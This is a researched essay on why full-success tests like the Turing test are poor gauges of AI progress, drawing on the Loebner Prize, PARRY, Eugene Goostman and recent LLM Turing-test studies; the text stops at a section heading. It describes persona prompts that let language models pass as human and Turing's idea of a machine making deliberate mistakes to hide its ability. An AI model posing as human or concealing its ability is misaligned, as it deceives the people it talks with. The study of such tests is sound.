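# When a valid test of full success makes a bad measure of AI progress

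## What a final criterion shows and what a progress metric must show

Researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems for two reasons. Sometimes they want to know whether a system has reached a goal, such as holding a conversation as well as a person does. Much more often, no system has reached the goal yet, and they want to know how much closer this year's systems are than last year's. One test often has to serve both purposes. The best-known example is the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and with a computer that pretends to be a person, and tries to identify the computer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the Turing test combines the two purposes in its statement that nobody can assess progress toward human-level AI without a test.

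A test can be good at confirming that a system has reached a goal and poor at measuring how close an unfinished system is. Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) describe this problem in *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* They were trying to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the breadth of a human mind. They saw broad agreement that several tests would make sense for a finished system: the Turing test, a video version of it, or a "Robot College Student" test in which a machine gets through university on the same terms as everyone else. But they could not find a test that would show a system to be 25, 50, or 75 percent of the way there.

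Candidate tests included the "coffee test" of Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters an ordinary American house and works out how to make coffee. Others were answering questions about a story, getting through the elementary school reading curriculum, and learning an arbitrary video game from experience. Some researchers thought each test captured the core of the problem, while others thought a narrow program could fake it. Goertzel and Wigmore thought the only way to learn who was right was to have many people try very hard for a long time. Fifteen years later, in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) still found no clear framework for measuring that progress.

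A final criterion is a test that, if passed in full, would give good evidence that a system has reached the goal. A progress metric is a score whose changes should show whether systems are moving toward a goal that none has reached yet. A partial score is any result on a final criterion short of a full pass.

### Why a partial score gives no distance

Suppose that scores on a test run from 0 to 100, and that the test is a valid final criterion, meaning that any system that scores 100 has the ability. This validity concerns only the top score, so it doesn't settle what a score of 40 means. A system might reach 40 with two-fifths of the ability, with almost all of it but one crippling gap, or with none of it but several tricks, which are methods that raise the score without the ability that a full pass would show. A progress metric has to be meaningful across the whole range, which requires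 two things that a valid top score doesn't guarantee. More ability must raise the score at the levels where systems now stand, and changes that don't affect the ability must leave the score roughly the same.

The philosopher Dennett (2004), in *Can Machines Think?*, first published in 1985, described a related asymmetry. Passing the Turing test would surely predict success on other tests of intelligence, but failing it does not predict failure on them, because the test is so severe. Dennett wrote that people "mis-imagine the test by orders of magnitude". He thought this severity suited Turing's purpose. According to Firschein's (1986) account of the essay in *Turing Tests*, Dennett believed that Turing wanted a philosophical "conversation-stopper", strong enough to satisfy the sternest sceptic, and never meant the test as a scientific tool for evaluating particular models of the mind.

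In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) imagines a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there decide to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can certainly fly, but helicopters, jets, bats and hummingbirds all fail, so the philosophers rightly conclude nothing from a failure. An engineer who went from a glider to a jet would have learned nothing from the test, because both would have failed. French adds that the Turing test "admits of no degrees" although intelligence plainly does, from spiders through sparrows and dogs to eight-year-old children.

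In *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, Whitby (1997) argued that the Turing test, read as a definition of intelligence, is all or nothing. It gives "no indication as to what a partial success ..." and no direct guidance on how to succeed. Whitby thought such a definition "worse than useless" for a field at an early stage. For example, ELIZA, a 1960s program, deceived some of the people who talked with it, but this did not put it nearer to intelligence than more sophisticated programs that deceived nobody. Whitby added that an all-or-nothing test does not make intelligence itself all or nothing, and there may be plenty of real half-way states that the test does not distinguish.

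### Tricky cognitive synergy

Goertzel and Wigmore suspected that the difficulty had a deeper cause than a poor choice of tests. They called a property of a system "tricky" if whether the system has it depends sensitively on the details of how the system works, and proposed that general intelligence under limited computing resources is tricky. One reason might be cognitive synergy, the idea that a general mind depends on many components working together.

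Goertzel and Wigmore's illustration is a system with ten components. It reaches human level with all ten, is dramatically impaired with eight, and can perhaps hardly do anything with six or seven. This would explain why early versions look unimpressive, but the argument needs a stronger supposition. It supposes that for any given task, some program simpler than any six of the components does the task much better than those six do. Goertzel and Wigmore call this "tricky cognitive synergy". If it holds, every intermediate test favours the wrong systems, because a narrow program written for the task will beat a general system that is more than half built.

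They said it would be true if components that can work inside a synergetic whole were both harder to create and more complicated than components for simpler systems. Both conditions seemed plausible to them because a component of a general system must handle other components' problems as well as its own, and because in their own project, OpenCog, fitting a process tightly to the others took more work than preparing a similar process to run alone.

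This is a conjecture, as Goertzel and Wigmore acknowledged ("We haven't proved anything here"), and it rests on one project and an intuition. It is also a convenient belief for the builders of an unfinished system, since it implies that "2/3 of an AGI system may not be much use" and that a lack of impressive results need not count against the design. Goertzel and Wigmore saw how this would look and denied any wish to avoid testing. Still, a team on a hopeless path could use the same defence, and the conjecture offers no way to distinguish that team from one on a promising path.

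Readers of the post suggested remedies. One proposed crediting a system with the coffee test only if it had a history of gradually learning that skill. Goertzel replied that a programmer could build in the final skill and have the system reveal it step by step. Another reader proposed combining many different tests. Goertzel objected that somebody would then have to weight the tests, and that different weights would put different systems on top.

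### Goodhart's law

The worry about faking is an instance of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes how Keith Hoskin reformulated the idea and Marilyn Strathern made it popular. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". How much worse the measure becomes depends on how its errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the simple model M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. In a test of AI, M could be the score, G the ability and ξ everything else that affects the score, including tricks. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the damage is slight.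 If ξ follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of G, then M and G correlate negatively among the top values of M. For the AI test, this means that a rare trick can add more points than any likely gain in ability, and that among the best scorers, the higher ones tend to have less of the ability. *Embedded Agency* (2019), following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms behind the law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The regressional kind needs only an imperfect correlation between measure and goal, as when a coach drafts basketball players on height alone. In the extremal kind, hard optimisation leads into a range where the old correlation no longer exists.

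The law also applies to full passes, whose weight as evidence depends on how the system achieved them. *The flawed Turing test*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a hypothetical school inspector who finds that the pupils know about the French Revolution, prime numbers and Mozart's operas, then learns that the principal foresaw the questions and that the school has taught nothing else for three years. By the same reasoning, if a program built to track rats across a city passed the Turing test, that would be very strong evidence of intelligence, while a pass by a program designed for the test would be much weaker evidence. A long and unrestricted interrogation reduces the problem because there is no fixed set of topics to prepare for. Partial scores lack that protection because narrow preparation is enough to earn the easy points.

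### False progress and hidden progress

People can make two errors when they read partial scores as distance from full success. False progress is a rise in the score that comes from tricks. Hidden progress is a rise in ability while the score stays at the bottom of its range, where the test can't distinguish between systems.

On a single test, the lower scores can come from tricks, while a team halfway to AGI may see no gain for its work. In the discussion under the 2011 post, a reader suggested the Hutter Prize, a reward for compressing text, as a measure that nobody could game. Goertzel answered that small gains would come from tweaks to existing compressors and would not lead toward AGI. A human-like mind attached to a compressor would probably do very well, but there might be no feasible steps between those tweaks and such a mind. Goertzel thought the same of the Loebner Prize, a yearly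 Turing test contest.

Hidden progress needs no exotic theory of mind. Take a task of ten steps, all of which must succeed, and assume that a system completes each step with the same probability, independently of the others. The probability of finishing is that figure to the tenth power:

| Success rate on each step | Success rate on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
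| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

An evaluator who gives twenty attempts to the system that gets each step right 70% of the time will probably record zero successes, the same result as for the 50% system. Improving from 80% to 95% on each step then takes success on the full task from rare to more likely than not. Real steps are not independent, and a system can sometimes recover from a mistake, so the curve for an actual task will differ, but it should still start flat wherever success requires many things to go right together.

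Whether false progress or hidden progress is worse depends on the goal. For a goal that people want, such as good translation, false progress is worse because it wastes money and makes the wrong research look good, while hidden progress mostly brings disappointment followed by a pleasant surprise. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks without help, hidden progress is worse. If a score stays at zero until shortly before the system can do the whole task, people feel reassured in the meantime and then have no time to build precautions. False alarms also do real harm, because they lead to premature precautions and, if repeated, may teach people to ignore the next one.

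### Seven conversions and a separate scale

Few people are content with a test that has nothing to report until the end, so they convert it into something that moves earlier. The common conversions are these:

- Ease the conditions. A shorter conversation, a narrower topic or less expert judges will lift scores off the floor. Dennett thought the unrestricted Turing test strong enough if people used it well, and complained that cheapened versions were everywhere.
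- Read a pass rate as a degree. If a program fools three judges in ten, someone will call it 30% human. The rate also depends on the judges and on the people the program competes with.
- Substitute a smaller task, on the theory that nobody could do it without the larger ability. This is the bet behind the coffee test, and researchers have usually found out whether it was sound only after a machine succeeded.
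- Score by resemblance to what a competent person produced, for instance by the words that a machine's translation shares with a human one.
- Split the task into milestones, intermediate steps that earn separate marks. This helps most against hidden progress, provided that the steps are ones a successful system would really take.
- Count outputs such as papers or lines of code. Counting is cheap, and it assumes that quality holds still while quantity grows.
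- Ask experts how near the goal is. They can weigh evidence that no score captures, and they can also share a mistake.

The alternative is to use the final criterion only to test for full success and build a separate scale to measure progress towards it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) came close to supplying the number that Goertzel and Wigmore could not find. They defined AGI as matching a well-educated adult, took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, and made each worth up to ten points. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

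That profile fits poorly with tricky cognitive synergy, which implies that a system with one component missing and several weak ones should be close to useless, because GPT-5 was not. A defender could answer that these ten are the wrong components, or that GPT-5 was a narrow system with very broad abilities rather than part of an AGI. Nobody can settle that without knowing what a finished AGI looks like, and the puzzle arose because we don't know.

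Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that their total can hide a serious weakness, since a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage and so have a kind of amnesia. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) shows how much the score depends on the method of averaging. The ordinary average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses, gives GPT-5 58% in Fourati's version of the scores. The geometric mean, which lowers the score for imbalance, gives 16%, and the stricter harmonic mean gives 0%. The geometric mean would also be zero, because the list contains a zero, but the formula replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Fourati judged that lenient averages exaggerate progress and strict ones reduce uneven but meaningful progress to almost nothing, so the same ten marks can produce either error. The proposed compromise, an average across the whole range from lenient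 to strict, gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. These results illustrate Goertzel's point about weights.

Burnell and colleagues would report a separate result for each of ten faculties instead of a total score. Their list is somewhat different and includes attention and social cognition. Each result would be the share of a representative sample of adults with a secondary education that the system outperforms. This requires good tests for every faculty, and they found large gaps in the existing tests for metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), attention, learning and social cognition.

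Another approach combines existing tests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes "benchmark stitching", a statistical method that puts many benchmarks, or standard tests, on a common scale so that researchers can compare models that took different tests. The method needs a supply of tests on which models have not reached the ceiling, because scores at the top of the range don't distinguish between systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that models can now reach that ceiling within months of a benchmark's release, and that it is unclear whether their similar scores reflect similar ability or preparation for the same target.

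A separate scale also has to be maintained if it is to show a trend. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the public record for 62 AI systems. Only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a measured time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with 50% success. When the evaluation organisation METR revised its time-horizon tests, the results for the seven systems that Costa could compare on both versions did not all change by the same factor. On the fitted line, a doubling of the time horizon under the old version corresponded to an increase by a factor of about 2.3 under the new one, so joining the two series without adjustment would have made progress look faster only because the tests had changed.

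## The Loebner Prize, a Turing test made easier to win

The Loebner Prize, an annual contest held from 1991 to 2019, paid for partial success on the Turing test. No program in 1991 could have passed the full test, so the organisers eased the conditions enough to give programs a chance.

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game for three players. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then gave the man's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, take this to mean that a machine passes if interrogators can tell it from a human no better than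 they can tell the man from the woman.

The interrogator may ask about anything. Turing compared the procedure to a viva voce, the oral examination by which examiners find out whether someone understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He imagined an interrogator asking a machine why its sonnet mentions a summer's day and not a winter's day, and whether Christmas isn't a winter's day. He set aside trying the game at once on existing computers, because he was asking whether any imaginable computer would do well. He forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. People later mistook that forecast for the pass mark.

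### Boston, November 1991

Hugh Loebner, who made theatre equipment in New York, wanted somebody to run the experiment. He offered $100,000 for the first program to pass the full test, and stipulated that a contest be held and a prize awarded every year. Robert Epstein of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies organised it, and Dennett chaired the prize committee. Shieber, a referee at the first contest, writes in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) that the committee saw no chance of any program passing Turing's test and therefore added two restrictions. Each program and each human participant would converse on a single topic, and the judges had to keep to it. The judges also had to talk as they naturally would with another person, without "trickery or guile". Discover (1992) reported that the committee planned to repeat this restricted test every year until computers were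 ready for an unrestricted one.

The committee advertised for judges in a newspaper and chose people with no special knowledge of computer science. *Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) describes the interviews, at which applicants chatted with ELIZA on an unconnected laptop. Joseph Weizenbaum, by then a member of the prize committee, had written ELIZA to imitate a psychotherapist who mostly turns the client's statements into questions. Before the contest began, this 25-year-old program had already convinced more than half of the applicants that it was a person.

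The contest took place on 8 November at Boston's Computer Museum. The organisers had planned for six programs and four people, but the rented computers failed, so only two of the people could take part. They also cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven to meet press deadlines. Ten judges talked with all eight participants and ranked them from least to most human-like. Each judge then drew a line across the ranking between the participants they thought were computers and those they thought were human. The ranking decided who won the $1,500 prize. The line was only for information, but the headlines were based on it.

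On average the judges ranked both people above all six programs, but five of the ten judges took the winning program, by Joseph Weintraub, for a person. Two made the same mistake with psychiatrist Kenneth Colby's program, which discussed relationship troubles, and one with a simulated seven-year-old. In total, the judges were wrong in eight of their sixty judgements of programs. Some also took one of the people, a Shakespeare enthusiast named Cynthia Clay, for a computer. Shieber counted three such judges, while Epstein and Seibel counted two. At least one of these judges thought that no human "would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare".

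The broken equipment may have helped the programs. The organisers had told the judges to expect at least two humans. Because there were exactly two, a judge who classified Clay as a computer had to classify at least one program as human. Epstein accepted that this could have forced a mistake in two cases.

The San Jose Mercury News ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel", and Weintraub advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test until Dennett threatened to sue. Epstein drew the opposite conclusion from the same contest, saying in a speech that "little progress has been made in the last twenty-five years", meaning since ELIZA. Shieber rejected both conclusions. The headlines reported false progress. Epstein mistook hidden progress for no progress, because he judged a whole research field by six programs, mostly written by amateurs.

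### Why whimsical conversation won

Weintraub's chosen topic was "whimsical conversation". His program used ELIZA's methods: it gave stock replies triggered by keywords and repeated the judge's own words with the pronouns switched, sometimes wrongly. When one judge admitted to not understanding a question, the program replied, "How do you know you can t say you understand the question", and went on to repeat the rest of the judge's sentence. A reply like that would expose the program in a conversation about burgundy wines, another of the day's topics, but it passes as a joke in a whimsical one. Shieber pointed out that whimsical conversation is a style rather than a topic, and that producing nonsense can't count as failure for a program that has promised it. Occasionally a reply fits by luck, and a judge can take it as a sign of a person.

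The same kind of program did worse without this cover. In the transcript Seibel quotes, the simulated seven-year-old answered questions about mathematics and about learning to read with the same line, "Acts are the way we make changes." The judge, Rose-Ann San Martino, concluded that it was "either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program".

The ban on trickery also protected Weintraub's program. At the press conference, Shieber asked him how he would have unmasked it. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but Shieber told him that the rules forbade this. Weintraub then suggested repeating a question several times, which the rules also forbade. Even the program's author could not think of a legal way to expose it. Shieber thought Weintraub thoroughly deserved to win for finding the loophole.

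### From PARRY to Eugene Goostman

Shieber called the trick "parry's finesse", after PARRY, Colby's 1971 program simulating a paranoid patient. Colby and Hilf describe how it worked in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews...* (1972). PARRY classified each thing the interviewer typed as malevolent, benevolent or neutral, adjusted its variables for fear, anger and mistrust accordingly, and picked a prepared sentence to match. If it recognised nothing in the input, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with its topic or started a new one. Most speakers would seem odd if they did that often, but a paranoid patient might well behave that way.

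Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that one of the two was a program. Colby and Hilf then sent pairs of transcripts to 100 other psychiatrists and asked them to say which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right, as were 32 of 67 computer scientists given the same task. Both results are about what guessing would give, although with only 41 replies the true rate for psychiatrists could be anywhere from just over a third to two-thirds. The design matters more than the sample size, because the judges could not ask PARRY anything, and the interviewers, who could, had no reason to probe for a machine. Colby and Hilf acknowledged that PARRY would fail if expert judges did the interviewing themselves. Weizenbaum mocked the experiment by proposing a model of autism that never responded, and so needed only a typewriter and no computer.

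Eugene Goostman, a program by Vladimir Veselov and two colleagues, used the finesse again. It played a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse gaps in its knowledge and mistakes in its English. At a University of Reading event in 2014, a third of the judges took it for human, and the organisers announced that it had passed the Turing test. They took Turing's forecast of a 70% chance of a right answer and made 30% wrong answers the pass mark. Temtsin and colleagues regard this as a plain misreading, because Turing's scoring compares the machine's results with those of the man in the original game. The BBC's *The hobbyists competing to make AI human* still gives 30% as Turing's rule. If it were the rule, Weintraub's program would have passed in 1991 with 50%. Temtsin and colleagues see the same device in a 2024 test of OpenAI's GPT-4, in which the researchers had the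 model play a terse young person who used slang and misspelled words.

### Springs and airfoils

Shieber's objection went beyond the judges' gullibility. He began from the logic of Turing's test, which is that people show their intelligence in conversation, so a machine whose conversation nobody can tell from a person's must be intelligent too. Passing is therefore sufficient for intelligence, but not necessary. This inference depends on open conversation, which can draw on almost anything a person knows how to do. If judges may raise only one subject and may not probe, a program can be indistinguishable from a person without being intelligent. Passing the restricted test therefore did not provide even a weaker form of the evidence that passing Turing's test would, and Shieber thought the restricted test arguably served no purpose at all.

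Nor did the topic rule make the problem smaller in a useful way. Shieber distinguished a domain from a task. Finance is a domain, and withdrawing money from an account is a task, which a machine can do. Someone who restricts conversation to finance still faces the whole task of conversation, just as a calculator that multiplied only even numbers would have been no easier to design. The boundary of a domain is also hard to police. The referees debated whether a judge discussing Washington, DC could ask about marmosets in the city's zoo. During the contest itself, a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees could not agree whether that was about Shakespeare. ("His brooding," she answered, and moved on.)

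Shieber then asked when a prize helps a technology, using human-powered flight as his example. In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. Paul MacCready's team won it in 1977 with the *Gossamer Condor*. Shieber gave two reasons for the success. The prize had a clear purpose, to draw people into a field where nobody was working, and its task lay just beyond existing technology. Engineers already understood the aerodynamics, materials and human physiology, and combining them was very hard but required no new basic discovery. A Paris newspaper had once offered a prize for a human-powered flight to Versailles and back, when the best flights covered about a metre, and nobody ever won it.

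The Kremer prize also kept its full criterion, paying nothing until somebody flew the entire course. By 1977 several teams were flying substantial distances under human power. Those distances were a valid measure of partial progress, since a longer flight required a better aircraft.

For the opposite case, Shieber imagined a da Vinci prize, founded in 1492 and awarded every year for the highest human-powered flight. The first winner wears springs on his shoes. A year is too short to invent the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, so the other entrants sensibly build bigger springs. After twenty-five years, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress, because all the entrants still use springs. Meanwhile, Leonardo has been studying anatomy and the flight of birds. According to Shieber, the work that eventually made the *Gossamer Condor* possible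 would not have raised anyone's score for centuries.

Shieber notes that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had used a similar image, of climbing a tree to reach the moon. Each branch brings the climber nearer to the moon, so a measurement of the remaining distance would be accurate, but it would be useless as a guide because no tree goes that far. Both images describe false progress, and Shieber's also describes hidden progress. He concluded, more hopefully than Dreyfus, that the relevant science was advancing in areas the contest could not measure.

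The next contests went as Shieber would have predicted. In 1992 the number of programs fell from six to three, and Weintraub won with the same strategy on the topic "men vs. women". He won the third contest too, with "Liberal or Conservative". Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) reported that judges at that contest mistook two of the five people for programs, and that one judge rated Weintraub's program more human than either of those two.

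Shieber's conclusion was broader than this evidence. He held that any behavioural test easy enough for the systems of the day would reward engineering tricks and so have no scientific interest. He cited the Message Understanding Conferences, where the US defence research agency DARPA tested language systems every year and entrants had moved towards keyword-spotting and templates. Yet he also wrote that researchers could set such limited tasks at the edge of current technology and score them without relying on lay judges, which is much of what he admired in the Kremer prize. He proposed replacing tests with a committee that would reward promising discoveries, whether or not they helped anyone in a present-day Turing test. This avoids rewarding tricks, but it depends on the committee recognising which discoveries are important. He returned to the design of prizes in 2016.

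### Loebner's reply

The exchange ran in *Communications of the ACM* in 1994. In a review of a later book by Shieber, Rapaport says the exchange made him well known among computer scientists. Loebner replied that he had three purposes: to advance AI, to perform a social experiment, and to develop the Turing test itself, which people had discussed for decades without trying. He expected the contest to "serve as a tool to measure the state of the art". Poor early winners did not worry him because he thought they would encourage others to enter.

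Loebner had two answers to the objection about springs. The first was that an annual prize gave people time for long-term work, because there would always be another contest. The second was that research often has benefits other than the one it was meant to produce. His example was Mozart, who complained in 1781 that the mail coach to Vienna had hurt his backside. Loebner suggested that if people had tried hard to fly with springs, they might have understood stress and strain sooner, and Mozart would have had a softer ride.

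The first answer fails because someone developing an airfoil gains nothing from next year's prize if next year's airfoil still loses to springs, and the $100,000 for a full pass already rewarded long-term work. The second is true of research in general, so it is no reason to spend the money on this contest in particular. The annual prize also could not measure the state of the art, because it went to the program with the best average rank, and a rank shows only how a program compares with that year's other entrants. Even if no entrant had used tricks, a list of winners could not have shown whether programs were improving.

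Loebner had a stronger case that the contest would help develop the Turing test. Shieber fairly objected that it was not a controlled experiment, but it did show how readily untrained judges assume they are talking to a person, how a rule against trickery protects a program, and how expert knowledge can lead judges to mistake a human for a program. These findings are useful for anyone planning a serious Turing test.

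### How the contest ended

The organisers soon changed the rules. From 1995 judges could talk about anything and play tricks, and Weintraub won again. A program that convinced half the judges would win a silver medal and $25,000. The gold medal and the $100,000 now required more than a text conversation. One reason, according to Temtsin and colleagues, was that some programs had made considerable progress in the game without showing any capacity for thought. Jason Hutchens, who wrote the 1996 winner, then wrote an article titled "How to pass the Turing test by cheating", according to the University of St Andrews' *The problem with the Loebner Prize*.

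As the conditions grew harder, the scores looked worse. By 2019, conversations in the traditional format lasted 25 minutes, and the BBC reported that winning programs typically scored about 30 out of 100 and that none had ever fooled half the judges. Weintraub's program had fooled half of them in 1991, in seven minutes under the easy rules, so scores from different years don't show whether programs got better or worse. Robby Garner, who won in 1998 and 1999, raised this problem in the discussion under *Loebner Prize 2019 (unofficial announcement from organiser)* (2019). One of his programs had fooled one or two judges in those years, and another had fooled over 20% of the judges at the 2014 event. He asked whether his work had improved or whether the later judges were more like ordinary people.

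Loebner wrote in a letter to Salon (2003) that he could hold the contest in his apartment, and he did so in 2004 and 2005. After he died in 2016 the money ran out. In 2019 the organiser called the traditional format "unsustainable", with no sponsors and "the same few entrants and technologies" each year. That September the contest became part of a public exhibition at Swansea University. AISB (2019), the British AI society that ran it, reported that 17 chatbots took part and that Steve Worswick's Mitsuku won for the fifth time. There were no hidden humans, and visitors knew they were talking to machines. By November 2020, when the BBC's *Robot Bores* called the competition "now defunct", nobody had won the silver or gold medal.

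The same article describes an online contest between Mitsuku, by then renamed Kuki, and Facebook's Blenderbot. Worswick had spent 15 years writing Kuki's rules by hand, while Blenderbot had learned to converse from large amounts of text. Kuki won about 79% of some 15,000 votes on which program talked more like a human. Kuki's owner ran the event, and Facebook did not know which version of its program was competing, so the margin means little. But hand-written rules were still ahead in 2020, only a few years before language models, which also learn from text, began to do well in Turing tests.

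## Turing tests of language models and the effect of stricter interrogation

Large language models (LLMs) made an unrestricted Turing test worth running again. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, kept Turing's three-player format. Each interrogator messaged a person and a program simultaneously on a split screen and had five minutes to decide which was the person. The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

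Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B with two kinds of prompt (the written instructions a model receives before a conversation). In the plain prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included background information such as recent news. In the other prompt, they also gave it a persona. In the study's preprint, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), the persona is a 19-year-old with limited knowledge who leaves out full stops and keeps replies very short. Like PARRY's paranoia and Eugene Goostman's age, this persona gives the interrogator a reason to excuse answers with little content. For comparison, Jones and Bergen also tested ELIZA and an older OpenAI model, GPT-4o, which received only the plain prompt.

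Their score, the win rate, is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the program as the human. Random guessing would give 50%. With the persona, GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games and Llama 56%. Without it they won 36% and 38%. ELIZA won 23% and GPT-4o 21%. The results differed between the two groups of players, and Jones and Bergen later ran a third study with conversations of fifteen minutes:

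| System | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | not tested |
| GPT-5, persona | not tested | not tested | 59% |
| Llama, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama, plain prompt | 26% | 47% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 28% | 42% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | not tested |

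### What the win rate measures

Instructing GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona raised its score by 37 points without changing the model. Replacing ELIZA with GPT-4.5 under the plain prompt added only 13 points. If these scores measured progress, they would imply that conversation programs did not improve between ELIZA in 1966 and GPT-4o in 2024, and that a few paragraphs of instructions then achieved more than all the earlier research.

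GPT-4o's 21% is also a poor guide to what it could do. In some earlier tests, each interrogator talked with a single partner and judged whether it was human. In one such test, interrogators took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time and ELIZA 22% (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*). Jones and Bergen cite 77% for GPT-4o with a persona in this two-player format. The format is probably easier for a program, since the interrogator has no real person to compare it with. But ELIZA did about equally well in both formats, so the lack of a persona probably explains more of GPT-4o's fall from 77% to 21% than the extra player does.

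A far more capable program can do as badly as ELIZA because interrogators look for signs of AI as well as signs of humanity. Some interrogators who judged ELIZA to be human said it was sarcastic, or that "I don't think AI would be so rude". Interrogators were also unusually accurate when they judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, so a model that knows a great deal has to hide it. Turing expected this, and suggested that a machine would have to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes so that its accuracy didn't give it away. The score is therefore a poor measure of progress, because it can fall as a model's ability rises.

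Jones and Bergen do not think the persona undermines the result. They argue that every program needs some instructions, and that developers could train the same behaviour into a model so that it needed no prompt. They add that a machine cannot win by tricks alone, because it competes with a real person in each game and has to seem more human than that person about half the time.

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 points and Llama's by 18, although the two models were about level without it, so models differ in how well they can play the part. But they lacked the judgement to choose it. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen said that models can appear human but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like". The researchers made that choice for them, by comparing five prompts and seven models in an exploratory study and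 keeping the combinations that worked best. The human witnesses had no such coaching, and Jones and Bergen acknowledge that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old. The 73% score is good evidence that GPT-4.5 can hold a short conversation that most people accept as human, but it measures the model together with the researchers' prompt.

Another oddity of the scale is that its target is 50%, because a program that interrogators cannot tell from a person should win half its games. When a program wins 73%, interrogators are noticing a difference and misreading it. Somebody who knew this could reverse every verdict and be right 73% of the time. If the goal is to be indistinguishable from a person, Llama's 56% is the better result.

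Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, argue that a machine should never score above 50%, and that a higher score shows the experimenters ran the test incorrectly. Jones and Bergen reply that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of a person, and that real people also differ in how well they fit that idea. This explains the 73% without assuming the experiment was faulty. It also means that the score depends on what the public expects of people and of AI, so the same program could score differently in 2026 and 2030.

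Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%, and they use ELIZA's low score to check that the interrogators could detect a program at all. Under the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 won 32 of its 76 games (42%) against Prolific participants. It met the criterion because that shortfall is small enough to be due to chance. Against the undergraduates it won 28% and failed. Had it won the same 42% against Prolific participants in ten times as many games, it would have clearly failed with them too. The criterion is therefore easier to meet in a smaller experiment, whereas a demanding criterion would be harder to meet with less data. Jones and Bergen claim a robust pass only for models with the persona.

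### What the interrogators asked

Turing imagined interrogators who asked about sonnets, chess and arithmetic. In 61% of the games, interrogators made small talk about personal details, such as the witness's day or job. In half of them, they asked about opinions, emotions, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation, and many reported only a feeling.

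The most accurate interrogators typed something strange, such as random keys or nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Few people did either. Jones and Bergen caution that these interrogators may have been better in general. The Loebner Prize's 1991 ban on trickery had ruled out both tactics. Questions about the weather or human experiences, such as being in love, were among the least effective, perhaps because models have learned from so much writing on those subjects.

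Every system in the table fooled the undergraduates less often than it fooled the Prolific participants. The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics, but they also did better with almost every other kind of question. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on what people on one campus have in common, such as current slang and places to eat lunch. With the persona, Llama's results differed by about 20 points between the two groups, roughly as much as the difference the persona itself made.

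Neither knowledge of LLMs nor frequent use of chatbots consistently predicted interrogators' accuracy, and age didn't either. An organiser therefore can't get stricter interrogators just by recruiting people who use chatbots every day.

### Longer conversations and stricter rules

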